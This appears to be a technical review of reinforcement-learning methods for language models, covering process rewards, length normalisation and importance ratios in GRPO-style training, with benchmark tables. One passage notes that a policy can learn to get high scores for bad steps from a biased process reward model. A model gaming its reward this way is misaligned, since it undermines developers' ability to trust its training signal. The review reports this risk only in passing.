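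Developers can train a model on such estimates and use its scores as rewards for steps. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that the best policy stays the same if the step reward is the advantage under any fixed policy, because the advantages along a response add up to its final score minus a constant for the prompt. They also prove that if the step reward is the Q-value, the expected score after the step, the best policy for the new reward can fall short of the true optimum by a third of the reward range. In a language model, adding up Q-values also favours longer responses. Ten steps that each leave a 50 per cent chance of success total 5 even if the final answer is wrong, while a correct solution in two steps can total at most 2.

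### Scoring steps

A process reward model reads the prompt and a partial solution and scores the latest step. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) describes a common design, in which the model makes its prediction at the last token of each step. Human labels are 0 or 1, while automatic labels are the percentage of a language model's continuations from the step that reach a correct answer.

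The best-known gain comes from a 2023 experiment in which Lightman and colleagues had people check every step of solutions to mathematics problems. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), a verifier trained on these labels performed about 8 per cent better than one trained on final answers. Fine-tuning used roughly 0.001 per cent as much computation as pre-training, and most of the expense came from the labels. However, the verifier judged finished candidate solutions, which is easier than rewarding a policy that is learning to exploit the verifier.

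According to *VeriGate* (2026), a process reward model in that second role may be biased or poorly calibrated, and a policy can learn to get high scores for bad steps. A program that checks the final answer is much harder to exploit. Adding up step scores also rewards solutions that are mostly right but still fail. Emadi gives the example of a 100-step solution in which each step has a 99 per cent chance of being correct. On average 99 steps are correct, but all 100 are correct only 37 per cent of the time.

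Wu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning*, add the practical objections that human labels do not scale, automatic ones are often unreliable, and the extra model takes memory away from training. Their method, SPRO, gets token credit from the policy itself. It starts from GRPO's advantage and adds, at token n,

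β · ( ρ₁ + … + ρ_n ) − the group's average of the same sum

where ρ is the log-ratio to the reference model and the average covers only responses that reach position n. Wu and colleagues report 12.9 per cent higher test accuracy than GRPO and 7.2 per cent higher than PRIME, which trains a separate process reward model. SPRO matched GRPO's performance with 29 per cent of the GPU hours and PRIME's with 15 per cent, and its responses were shorter.

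Their justification is Rafailov and colleagues' result that every language model is optimal for some reward, but that reward need not be the one the developer wants. The extra term also has an odd effect on average: it pushes the policy away from the reference model and amplifies whatever training has already changed, right or wrong. This is because the log-ratios of earlier tokens average to zero when multiplied by ω_n, as in the section on the KL penalty. Apart from a complication due to GRPO's division by length, that leaves only ρ_n · ω_n, which is the token-level KL gradient with its sign reversed. Some of the speed may come from this effect rather than from better credit assignment, and running plain GRPO with a reversed KL penalty would help to test that.

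### Sentences first, then tokens

*S2T-RLHF* starts from the observation that people judge claims, refusals and tone, which are properties of sentences. It keeps an ordinary reward model that scores complete responses and splits the score in two stages:

1. For each sentence, the program substitutes several alternatives and records how the score and the sentence's internal representation change. A regression on these changes gives a vector describing the sentence's influence on the score.
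2. A bargaining formula from game theory turns the vectors into positive shares of the total. It discourages allocations that leave any sentence with almost nothing.
3. A small network, trained along with the policy, divides each sentence's share among its tokens.

In practice, the shares scale the advantage that PPO already uses, within fixed limits. Most of the extra computation is in the first step, because each alternative sentence requires another call to the reward model.

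The experiments used Gemma-2-9B as the policy and a two-billion-parameter reward model. GPT-4o-mini rated the method's responses better than those of standard RLHF in about 53 per cent of comparisons and worse in 36.5 per cent. The researchers also tested each stage alone.

| Opponent | Full method preferred | Opponent preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence shares only | 54.5% | 35.4% |
| Token shares only | 48.6% | 41.6% |

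Token shares alone came closer to the full method than sentence shares did, so these preferences do not support sentences as the better unit. The argument for sentence shares is that they were less likely than token shares alone to destabilise early training at high learning rates. The full method earned the highest reward, but its model also moved furthest from the reference model, so a comparison at equal KL divergence would be fairer.

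Whatever unit the scheme uses, all the shares are positive, so a false sentence in a well-rated answer still gets credit, though less of it. The shares also depend on the whole response, including text after the token, so multiplying by them changes the average gradient, whereas using a value model with λ = 1 does not.

### Dropping the token-level critic

Han and Hu note that token advantages are often hard to estimate because they require a value function over prefixes. GRPO doesn't need a value function, but it has to generate several responses per prompt. Sequence-Level PPO, proposed by Wang, Li and colleagues in *SPPO*, treats the complete response as one action and learns a single expected score for it. The advantage is the actual score minus the expected score, so training doesn't need several responses per prompt.

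The method does not try to assign credit within a response, so in the 1,000-token example its learned baseline would be 0.5 and the 999 random updates would all remain. Wang and colleagues still report that, on mathematics benchmarks, it clearly beat standard PPO and matched group-based methods that use more computation. This suggests that PPO's token-level value estimates did more harm than good on these long solutions, though accurate token credit could still help.

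### Are step labels statistically easier to learn from?

If step labels made learning fundamentally easier, their cost might be unavoidable. Jia and colleagues prove that under certain conditions they do not. Suppose a learner has n recorded attempts of H steps each, with only the total reward for each attempt. It looks for step rewards whose sums fit these totals by least squares. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the estimated value of a new policy is at most a constant times

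H^{3/2} · √( C · log( M / δ ) / n )

M is the number of candidate reward functions, one of which must be correct. C, the coverage, is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes an action in a state and how often the policy that generated the data took it. Learning from step labels requires similar coverage, so learning from the total reward is worse by at most a polynomial in H.

The result is surprising because one step's reward could be too high and another's too low by the same amount, leaving the sum correct. The proof relies on states that trajectories in the data reach and leave in many different ways. The errors before such a state would have to cancel the errors after it for every combination of paths in and out, which is possible only if the errors hardly vary from path to path.

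In a language model, each prefix has exactly one history, so that argument helps little. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, when they discuss DPO, that C then becomes essentially the ratio for complete responses. If a new policy makes every token of a 100-token response 10 per cent more likely, the ratio for that response is about 13,800. The theorem still gives step labels no advantage, but its guarantee is very weak for either kind of label. Jia and colleagues infer that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the algorithms, but the theorem is too weak to establish that for token-by-token generation.

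It also covers only data collected in advance. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to a learner that gathers its own data. Total rewards are again nearly as good as step rewards if some fixed set of distributions covers the states that all policies reach, and if the learner's function classes can represent the true values and rewards. The learner has to fit the rewards and values together. If it fits a reward model first and then explores with it, it can fail however much data it collects, because the exploration may never reach the informative cases.

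Credit assignment can be hard for reasons unrelated to length. Chen and colleagues also construct two-step problems where the reward depends on d numerical features through a simple nonlinear function. The number of attempts needed grows roughly as d² with step rewards, but exponentially in d with only the total reward.

Emadi's argument is about length. He models reasoning as a chain of abstract states, such as whether the work so far is sound, and assumes that every step blurs the difference between a good and a bad past by a factor η below 1. A step can then be evaluated from final results only if it lies within about

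log( n · Δ² ) / log( 1/η )

steps of the end, where n is the number of attempts and Δ² is the strength of the original signal. With 10,000 attempts, Δ² = 0.2 and η = 0.85, the limit is 47 steps. Doubling the data adds only about four more. Sampling more attempts at the same problem helps less than it seems to, because their results are correlated. With a correlation of 0.1, any number of them is worth at most ten independent ones. On this account, a value model that predicts a constant for early steps is making the best use of its data.

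How quickly the signal fades depends on the task, because it fades when later steps can repair or conceal an early mistake. In the 1,000-token example it does not fade, since nothing after the 400th token affects the result. Emadi's result does not conflict with Jia and colleagues' theorem, because his assumptions differ from theirs and C grows exponentially with the number of steps in his setting.

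Training on outcomes can sometimes teach a model about individual steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a model that writes out its thoughts before judging whether a solution is correct. If its judgements are accurate and the outcome depends largely on whether the steps are correct, its thoughts must contain information about the steps. This reasoning fails when the model can guess the outcome from superficial features, or when solutions with bad steps often reach the right answer.

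### Dividing by length

After choosing the advantages, the developer has to combine the token losses. GRPO averages over the tokens in each response, then over the responses. DAPO, a 2025 variant, averages over the tokens in all responses at once. Dr. GRPO, also from 2025, drops the division by response length. The table shows the effect of these rules on two wrong answers of 100 and 1,000 tokens, each with an advantage of −1, leaving out factors common to both.

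| Rule | Weight per token, short answer | Weight per token, long answer | Total, short | Total, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average per response (GRPO) | −0.01 | −0.001 | −1 | −1 |
| Average over all tokens (DAPO) | −0.0009 | −0.0009 | −0.09 | −0.91 |
| No length division (Dr. GRPO) | −1 | −1 | −100 | −1,000 |

Only the proportions within a row matter much, because changing the step size can offset a common factor. GRPO's rule has the same average gradient as REINFORCE with each advantage divided by the length of the response. A 100-token response therefore receives ten times the penalty of a 1,000-token response if both are wrong, and ten times the reward if both are correct. Once a response is probably wrong, a longer ending reduces the penalty, while a shorter ending increases the reward for one that is probably right.

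*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) concludes that high accuracy leads to shorter responses and low accuracy to longer ones, but the formula alone does not imply this. Advantages within a group add up to zero, so if right and wrong answers to a prompt have the same distribution of lengths, the pressure to shorten right answers and the pressure to lengthen wrong ones cancel at any accuracy. The rule mainly makes wrong answers longer relative to right ones. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that wrong answers were longer than correct ones when Qwen3-1.7B-Base trained with GRPO's averaging, though difficult problems also tend to produce answers that are longer and more often wrong.

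Developers disagree about which rule is neutral. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for practitioners, warns that averaging over all tokens lets long responses dominate the loss and favours length. *Learning When to Think* (2026) adopts that same rule because its model has brief and long modes, and averaging per response would weaken training on the long mode, which handles the hardest problems. Both describe the weights correctly, but the gradient of expected reward weights every token's term equally. By that standard, the neutral choice is to stop dividing by length, as Dr. GRPO does. Han and Hu note that Dr. GRPO amounts to REINFORCE with a baseline. Averaging over all tokens is close to this, except that the divisor, the total number of tokens, varies between batches.

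Dr. GRPO also stops dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. That division gives extra weight to prompts that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that removing both divisions reduces the bias but makes the gradient noisier.

### Experiments on averaging

The neutral rule does not always train the best model. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Balanced Aggregation* that when wrong answers are longer than right ones, averaging over all tokens gives the wrong answers more total weight. If wrong answers average 2,000 tokens and right ones 1,000, the push away from wrong answers has twice the weight of the push towards right ones. Huang and colleagues call this imbalance a bias. The update still follows the gradient of expected reward, but it could be less stable because it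 mostly pushes the model away from wrong answers.

The proposed alternative averages over the tokens of all correct responses and, separately, over the tokens of all incorrect ones, then weights each average by the number of responses it covers. Correct and incorrect responses have equal total weight, as in GRPO, but tokens within each set count equally regardless of response length.

They trained two models on two sets of mathematics problems, with 16 responses per prompt and 500 updates, and changed only the averaging. Each cell gives average accuracy over six benchmarks, first at its peak and then at the end of training.

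| Model and training data | Per response | All tokens | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 35.8%, 34.5% | 36.0%, 33.6% | 36.3%, 34.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 49.5%, 44.8% | 48.8%, 43.6% | 49.3%, 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.1%, 31.7% | 35.4%, 32.9% | 34.2%, 33.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.1%, 46.1% | 48.4%, 43.5% | 48.8%, 46.4% |

Balanced averaging came first in five of the eight comparisons, but the evidence for it is modest because one lead was 2.1 points and the others were at most 0.4. The pattern is clearer for averaging over all tokens, which lost the most accuracy between its peak and the end of training in every row.

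Huang and colleagues attribute the differences between models to response length. Lengths varied more in the seven-billion-parameter model, which hurts averaging per response. The smaller model had a larger length gap between right and wrong answers, which hurts averaging over all tokens. This explanation fits most of the results, but it is still a hypothesis because it rests on only two models. They also cite as evidence the loss, which stayed well above zero under all-token averaging and near zero under the other rules. The arithmetic produces this pattern whenever wrong answers are longer, even in a healthy run.

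Liu and colleagues studied the same division by response length in Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a method related to GRPO that uses one importance ratio for each response. They multiplied each response's loss by its length, which cancels the division and gives tokens in long and short responses equal weight. The table compares GSPO with and without this change on four mathematics benchmarks for the smaller model and two for the larger.

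| Model | Accuracy, GSPO | With length restored | Average tokens, GSPO | With length restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 37.3% | 41.3% | 2,611 | 3,940 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 68.0% | 80.0% | 6,757 | 11,014 |

These gains are much larger than those from balanced averaging, but the responses are also 51 and 63 per cent longer. Liu and colleagues regard longer responses as a sign of greater ability, but Wu and colleagues obtained shorter and more accurate responses, so accuracy can improve without added length. A test with a fixed token budget would show how much of the gain comes from better reasoning rather than longer reasoning.

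The effect of dividing by response length also depends on the rest of the algorithm. When Liu and colleagues trained a model that reads images and text, its responses grew longer under GRPO and collapsed to short ones under GSPO, although both methods average per response. They attribute the difference to clipping, which in GSPO discards entire responses whose ratio has moved too far. With their settings, it discarded more wrong answers than right ones, so the remaining updates came mostly from correct answers, for which dividing by length favors shorter responses.

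On six visual reasoning benchmarks, restoring the length raised GSPO's average accuracy from 43.6 to 45.6 per cent, while GRPO reached 44.0. Adding harder mathematics problems to the training data also stopped the collapse, without changing the loss. GSPO's accuracy stayed at 43.6 per cent with the new data, however, and restoring the length still raised it to 45.9. Preventing very short responses therefore cannot explain the whole gain.

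## Reusing old samples: token ratios and response ratios

Importance ratios correct the REINFORCE gradient when responses come from a rollout policy, μ, that differs slightly from the current policy. Developers can use one ratio for the whole response or a separate ratio for each token.

### Why the policies differ

Zheng and colleagues explain that developers split large batches into several updates because generation time depends on the longest responses, and adding processors does not shorten it. By the eighth update, the policy has changed seven times since generating the batch. Asynchronous systems generate text while training continues, so several versions of the model may each write part of one response.

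Even with identical weights, the inference software that generates text and the training software give slightly different results, because each uses routines tuned for its own speed. The inference software's results can also vary between runs on the same input.

Mixture-of-experts models make these differences larger. In each layer of such a model, a router picks a few of many sub-networks, called experts, to process each token. A small numerical change can switch the router to a different expert. In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that a single update to the 48-layer model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base changed about 10 per cent of the experts it used for the same response.

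The importance ratio of token n combines both kinds of difference. Write π_old for the rollout policy's weights run in the training software. Then

w_n = π(y_n | s_n) / μ(y_n | s_n) = [ π_old(y_n | s_n) / μ(y_n | s_n) ] × [ π(y_n | s_n) / π_old(y_n | s_n) ]

The first factor measures the disagreement between the two programs, and the second measures how much the policy has changed in training since it generated the response.

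### The exact correction and the token-level substitute

The importance ratio of a complete response is the product of its token ratios:

W(y) = π(y | x) / μ(y | x) = w₁ × w₂ × … × w_T

Multiplying each reward R by W turns an average over the rollout policy's responses into an average over the current policy's, because a response that the current policy would write twice as often counts twice. With ω_n again standing for ∇ log π(y_n | s_n), the gradient of expected reward is

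response ratio: E_μ[ W(y) · R · ( ω₁ + … + ω_T ) ]

This is correct however far apart the policies are, as long as μ can produce every response that π can, but the estimate can be noisy. Suppose the token ratios vary independently around 1 by about 7 per cent. For responses of 1,000 tokens, the average of W² is then about 147, so an estimate from a batch of 1,024 responses is only as precise as one from about seven fresh responses. Han and Hu warn that in long agent tasks W can span several orders of magnitude, so a handful of responses dominate the batch.

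Most methods therefore weight each token by its own ratio:

token ratios: E_μ[ R · ( w₁ω₁ + … + w_Tω_T ) ]

Zheng and colleagues derive this substitute from the exact objective. Write each token ratio as 1 + d_n, where d_n is small. Multiplying out the product gives

W = 1 + ( d₁ + … + d_T ) + ( d₁d₂ + d₁d₃ + … ) + …

Dropping every term that multiplies two or more of the d's leaves 1 + Σ d_n. This differs from the sum of the token ratios only by a constant, so the two expressions have the same gradient. Since the gradient of w_n is w_nω_n, taking the gradient gives the token-ratio formula. When the two policies are identical, every ratio is 1 and both formulas reduce to REINFORCE.

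The expansion is accurate only when the sum of the d's is small, not just each d. Over 1,000 tokens with a ratio of 1.001 each, the product is 2.72 and the linear estimate is 2. With a ratio of 1.01 each, the product is about 21,000 and the estimate is 11. The next section covers bounds on this error.

### What token ratios leave uncorrected

*Sequence-level vs. Token-level Importance Sampling in RL for LLMs*, a blog post, distinguishes three mismatches between old samples and the current policy. For each token, the old policy generated the token itself, the prefix before it, and the ending that led to the reward, but a token ratio corrects only for the choice of token.

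The third mismatch can reverse the direction of an update. Suppose the old and current policies both start with A half the time. After an A, the old policy writes another A 10 per cent of the time, while the current policy does so 90 per cent of the time. AA gets a reward of 1, AB gets 0, and anything that starts with B gets 0.5. Under the current policy, responses that start with A have an average reward of 0.9, so A is the better first token. But the average is only 0.1 in the old policy's stored responses, and the first A has a token ratio of 1, so token-level training makes it less likely. The response ratio gives AA a weight of 9, which restores the correct average of 0.9.

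Policies rarely differ this much after a few updates. The post's author at first found the response-level view more convincing but later came to prefer token ratios, which are steadier and whose error grows gradually as the policies diverge. *FlashREINFORCE (2026)*, a method for training agents asynchronously, also keeps the token ratio because products of ratios over long prefixes are too noisy.

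### GSPO: one ratio per response

In the GSPO paper, Zheng and colleagues from Alibaba's Qwen team reject token ratios on theoretical grounds. They argue that because the reward is given to the whole response, the correction should also apply to the whole response, and they call GRPO's objective "ill-posed". They add that importance sampling relies on averaging over many samples, whereas GRPO draws only one token from each next-token distribution.

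The second argument is weak because training averages over many prefixes, and one token per prefix is enough to get the surrogate's gradient right on average. Han and Hu show that the token-level and response-level estimators are both unbiased, but for different objectives.

GSPO does not use W itself, because a few tokens could make it fluctuate dramatically and each response length would need its own clipping range. It takes the T-th root, which is the geometric mean of the token ratios:

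s(y) = W(y)^(1/T) = exp( ( log w₁ + … + log w_T ) / T )

In the earlier example, the products 2.72 and 21,000 become 1.001 and 1.01. GSPO multiplies the response's advantage by s(y), so every token in the response gets the same weight. It also clips whole responses. With the published settings, it drops a response with a positive advantage once s exceeds 1.0004, and one with a negative advantage once s falls below 0.9997. The corresponding limits for GRPO's token ratios were 1.27 and 0.8.

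The test used a model fine-tuned from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, with four updates per batch. With equal computation, GSPO reached higher training accuracy than GRPO and did better on competition mathematics and two programming benchmarks, even though it discarded about a hundred times as many tokens. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that GRPO's token-level gradients are noisy. Qwen says GSPO contributed to the Instruct, Coder and Thinking versions of Qwen3.

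Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* that taking the root makes GSPO's correction biased too. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object in *VESPO* that the size of the error depends on response length. If every token ratio is 1.001, GSPO gives responses of 100 and 1,000 tokens the same weight of 1.001, but their true ratios are 1.11 and 2.72. A fixed clipping limit on s also allows larger response ratios for longer responses. An s of 1.0004 corresponds to a response ratio of 1.49 at 1,000 tokens and about 55 at 10,000.

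*Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization (2026)* also criticises the clipping, because an average over the response can hide large local changes. In a response of 1,000 tokens, one token whose probability has risen by 40 per cent raises s to only 1.0003, so GSPO keeps the response. If every token has instead become only 0.05 per cent more likely, s rises to 1.0005 and GSPO discards the whole response.

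### The December experiments

Five months after the GSPO paper, Zheng and several of the same colleagues used the first-order expansion to defend the token-level objective. They now treated the mismatch between a response-level reward and token-level ratios as an approximation that developers had to keep accurate, rather than as a flaw in itself. They also went back to clipping individual tokens. In a footnote, they wrote that this had "worked decently" and left the clipping of whole responses to future work. Their experiments did not include GSPO, so the change of position does not rest on a direct comparison.

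Their test algorithm, MiniRL, is REINFORCE with token ratios, a group-mean baseline and token clipping. It does not divide by response length. A token drops out of the update if its advantage is positive and π/π_old exceeds 1.27, or if its advantage is negative and π/π_old falls below 0.8. Clipping therefore depends only on updates since the rollout, not on the disagreement between the two programs. The weight w_n accounts for both and is capped at 5.

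The model, again a fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, trained on 4,096 mathematics problems with 1,024 responses per update. The researchers deliberately increased the disagreement between the inference and training programs by using 8-bit numbers for inference and 16-bit numbers for training. They measured accuracy on 90 competition problems, with 32 attempts at each. In total, they used hundreds of thousands of GPU hours.

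They also tested routing replay, which keeps the experts from changing during an update. The training software reuses the experts from an earlier pass instead of letting the router choose again. The R2 version reuses the experts that the training software selected with the rollout weights. R3 reuses the inference software's selections, so it also reduces the discrepancy between the two programs. The drawback of both versions is that the update improves a policy with fixed experts, which differs slightly from the policy that will later generate text. R2 avoids this in the first update of each batch, because the router would have chosen the same experts anyway.

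| Updates per batch | Version | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MiniRL | Best accuracy, most stable |
| 1 | Divided by response length | Stable, lower accuracy |
| 1 | No importance ratios | Rapid collapse |
| 1 | With R3 | No gain in accuracy |
| 2 or 4 | Without clipping or without replay | Early collapse |
| 2 | Clipping and replay | R2 better than R3 |
| 4 or 8 | Clipping and replay | R3 better than R2 |

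The lower accuracy with length division fits the earlier account of how this division alters the objective. The results for replay suggest a trade-off between changing the target policy and keeping the ratios close to 1. With one or two updates per batch, R3's change to the policy seems to hurt more than the steadier ratios help, but the steadier ratios matter more as the number of updates grows. Stable runs reached similar peak accuracy regardless of the number of updates per batch.

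Zheng and colleagues say the collapse without ratios happened because omitting them breaks the first-order approximation, but that cannot be the whole explanation. The logarithm of W also equals the sum of the d's to first order, and its gradient is Σ ω_n, with no weights, so to this order the expansion gives no reason to prefer either version. The ratios must have mattered because some differences were not small. For example, if the inference software gives a token a probability of one in a thousand and the training software gives it one in a hundred thousand, the token's weight when it appears in a sample is 0.01 with ratios and 1 without them.

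### Do the weights matter if clipping is on?

Other experiments found that training can work without importance ratios. In *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) start from the penalised objective, with the current policy as the reference model. At its optimum, the reward minus the scaled log-ratio is the same for every response to a prompt. They define a loss that penalises differences in this quantity between sampled responses. The first gradient step on this loss is REINFORCE with the group's mean reward as the baseline, and the derivation does not assume that the responses came from the current policy.

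This does not make old data safe to reuse. In an example from Yao and colleagues, three actions have rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1, and the rollout policy chooses them with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The mean reward is 0.58. Without ratios, the push towards an action is its rollout probability times its reward above the mean, which gives 0.132 for the second action and 0.042 for the third. If training keeps using this data, it settles on the second action, although the third has a higher reward. They conclude that updates must be limited, and that clipping can do this.

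They tested this on grade-school mathematics with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. With GRPO's usual clipping range of 0.2, removing the ratios made almost no difference, while REINFORCE without clipping collapsed. Widening the range to 0.6 below 1 and 2.0 above, still without ratios, sped up training, which stayed stable except when all the data came from the initial model.

Yao and colleagues then removed the weight s(y) from GSPO but kept its clipping. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, with the rollout model refreshed every eight updates, the training curves with and without the weight mostly overlapped. They call the result preliminary, but it is likely to hold because s(y) stays so close to 1. Their clipping limits kept a response with a positive advantage only while s(y) was below 1.0008, and one with a negative advantage only while s(y) was above 0.9994. Since s(y) is an average over a long response, it should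 rarely move far in the other direction either. Multiplying a gradient by 0.9995 or 1.0005 changes it very little, so s(y) mainly determines which responses are discarded.

The collapse of MiniRL without ratios does not contradict this. It happened with one update per batch, when π equals π_old and clipping has no effect, so the ratios were the only protection against the mismatch between the programs. The December experiments did not remove the ratios in runs where clipping was active.

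Ratios also matter if developers remove clipping. Bai, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization*, replaced it with a KL penalty relative to a recent copy of the policy. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on responses up to 16 versions old and compared three weightings. Token ratios preserved held-out accuracy, but it fell substantially with GSPO's geometric mean and with no weights. One would expect these two to fail similarly if the geometric mean is nearly always close to 1. In other runs, however, models with 8 and 32 billion parameters collapsed when trained with token ratios alone, without clipping or the KL penalty.

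Bai and colleagues also prove that token ratios can lead to the right policy even when old policies wrote the prefixes and endings. Their update gives token n the coefficient

R − β · ( ρ_n + … + ρ_T )

where ρ is the log-ratio to the recent copy. The coefficient includes the later log-ratios that the token-level KL gradient leaves out. At the penalised optimum, β times each log-ratio is the change in soft value that the token causes. These changes add up to R − V(s_n), so the coefficient equals V(s_n), which depends only on the prefix. It then acts like a baseline. At any given prefix, the average of w_nω_n is zero, so the update stops there whoever wrote the rest of the response. Without the ratio, the average of ω_n over the old policy's tokens is generally not zero, and training moves away from the optimum.

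The proof also shows that no other policy is a stopping point if the old policies cover all the relevant prefixes and the model can adjust each next-token probability independently. The practical method limits the size of each log-ratio and normalises rewards within groups, so the guarantee does not hold exactly for it. In all seven comparisons with old samples, the practical method had higher average accuracy than GRPO, by up to 2.6 points.

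*Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy (2026)* proposes a compromise between using ratios and dropping them. It treats each token from the rollout policy as a proposal for the current policy and applies a random acceptance test. Accepted tokens get a weight of 1, and rejected tokens keep their ratios. The paper proves that this narrows the gap between the token-level and response-level gradient estimates.

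### Correcting the prefix as well

Zhang and colleagues weight each token by the product of the ratios up to and including that token:

C_n = w₁ × w₂ × … × w_n

This cumulative ratio corrects both the choice of the token and the probability of reaching its prefix. It leaves out the ratios of later tokens, which average to 1. If the advantage depends only on the text so far, those later ratios add only noise, and Zhang and colleagues prove that the gradient is unbiased and that C_n varies less than W. When the two policies are close, the variance of W is about T/n times that of C_n, so for the 100th token of a 1,000-token response, the variance of W is about ten times as large.

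Their algorithm, Cumulative Token Policy Optimization (CTPO), does not meet the condition. Like GRPO, it gives every token an advantage based on the final reward, which depends on the ending that the old policy wrote. In the earlier example with A and B, the cumulative ratio of an opening A is still 1, and training still makes A less likely. CTPO corrects the mismatch in prefixes but not in endings. With a final reward instead of a true token advantage, only the full product W corrects both.

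The logarithm of C_n also varies more as the number of tokens, n, grows. If the token ratios vary independently, its standard deviation grows with the square root of n, and measurements during training closely matched this. A fixed clipping range therefore hardly affected early tokens but removed up to 20 per cent of late ones. CTPO widens the range to match, keeping C_n between exp(−0.025√n) and exp(0.05√n). These limits are 0.78 and 1.65 at token 100, and 0.29 and 12 at token 2,500.

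In the tests, models could run Python code while solving competition mathematics problems and could use up to 8,000 tokens per attempt. The scores are averages over four competitions.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 43.2% | 54.6% |
| GSPO | 47.7% | 55.5% |
| CTPO, fixed clipping range | not tested | 55.7% |
| CTPO | 51.4% | 58.8% |

On the larger model, the cumulative ratio with a fixed clipping range beat GSPO by only 0.2 points. Nearly all of CTPO's advantage on that model came from the way it clips, and most of the gain from clipping came from one competition, where accuracy rose from 55.5 to 65.0 per cent.

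### VESPO: limiting the full response ratio

Shen and colleagues work with W itself, without taking a root, and control the noise by changing how the weight depends on it. They look for a distribution over responses, Q, that stays close to the rollout policy, leans towards the current policy and keeps the average of W below a fixed limit. Formally, Q minimises

KL(Q ‖ μ) − α · E_Q[ log W ], subject to E_Q[ W ] ≤ C

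The solution is proportional to μ · W^α · exp(−λW), where λ depends on the limit C. After rescaling so that a ratio of 1 gets a weight of 1, the weight on a response's gradient is

φ(W) = W^a · exp( b · (1 − W) )

Variational Sequence-level Soft Policy Optimization (VESPO) uses a = 2 and b = 3 for positive advantages, and a = 3 and b = 2 for negative ones. Shen and colleagues chose these values by experiment. The next table compares the resulting weights with GSPO's for a 1,000-token response, before GSPO's clipping.

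| Response ratio W | VESPO, positive advantage | VESPO, negative advantage | GSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.006 | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.34 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 1.08 | 1.001 |
| 5 | 0.0002 | 0.04 | 1.002 |

An exact correction would give a response with a ratio of 5 a weight of 5, but VESPO gives it a weight near zero. VESPO also reduces the influence of good responses that have already become more likely and bad ones that have already become less likely, as PPO's clipping does for individual tokens. It therefore acts more like smooth clipping than a correction for old samples.

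Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base with up to 64 updates per batch and averaged its accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks. The training tolerated old samples well.

| Updates per batch | GRPO | GSPO | VESPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54.0% | 59.9% | 70.0% |
| 8 | 57.0% | 59.1% | 70.0% |
| 16 | 51.1% | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| 32 | 52.4% | 50.0% | 64.5% |
| 64 | 48.6% | 47.6% | 61.8% |

VESPO's gains were smaller on models that don't use a mixture of experts. With eight updates per batch, it led by 1.5 points on a three-billion-parameter Llama model. On Qwen3-8B-Base it tied at 60.9 per cent with SAPO, which applies smooth limits to token ratios. On the mixture-of-experts model, SAPO's accuracy fell to 20.9 per cent at 32 updates per batch. The baselines ran with their published settings, so some might have done better if tuned for such old samples.

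In a separate test of the disagreement between inference and training software, VESPO without routing replay matched GRPO with R2 routing replay. Adding R2 to VESPO gave the highest reward, so replay still helped when the weight was applied at the response level.

Shen and colleagues also tried VESPO with GSPO's length-normalised ratio, and training collapsed after about 350 steps. They blame the normalisation for letting long responses dominate the gradient. Judging by the formula, a simpler explanation is that nearly every ratio is close to 1 after the root is taken, where φ is also close to 1, so the normalised version hardly limits the influence of old samples. GSPO uses the same ratio, but its hard clipping limits are narrow enough to affect ratios this close to 1.

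## How the approximation error grows with response length

Token ratios don't correct for the prefixes having been sampled from the old policy, so the surrogate objective becomes less accurate as training changes how often the policy reaches each prefix. Researchers have tried to bound this error in several papers. With such a bound, developers would know how far a policy can safely move from the old one.

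The previous section's two-token example, with rewards of 1 for AA, 0 for AB and 0.5 for anything that starts with B, shows where the error comes from. Suppose the probability of starting with A rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the probability of following it with another A rises from 0.1 to 0.9. Expected reward rises from 0.30 to 0.86, a gain of 0.56, but the surrogate predicts a gain of only 0.24. The missing 0.32 is the product of the 0.4 increase in the probability of the first A and the 0.8 increase in the probability of the second A given the first. The surrogate would be exact if either probability had stayed the same.

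### The classical bound

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let g_t(s) be the change in expected reward if the current policy chooses token t after prefix s and the rollout policy writes the rest. Then

true change in expected reward: Σ_t E_π[ g_t(s_t) ]

surrogate's prediction: Σ_t E_μ[ g_t(s_t) ]

The two formulas differ only in which policy generates the prefixes. The first formula is exact even though the rollout policy generates the endings, because the terms for later tokens account for changes to the endings.

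Two factors limit the difference. The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities. Let ε be the largest such distance between the two policies' next-token distributions at any prefix. A token's advantage is at most 1 in size, so g_t is at most 2ε. The distance between the two distributions over prefixes grows by at most ε per token, so at position t it is at most (t − 1)ε. The error at position t is at most twice the product of these factors, and adding up the positions gives

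error ≤ 2T(T − 1)ε²

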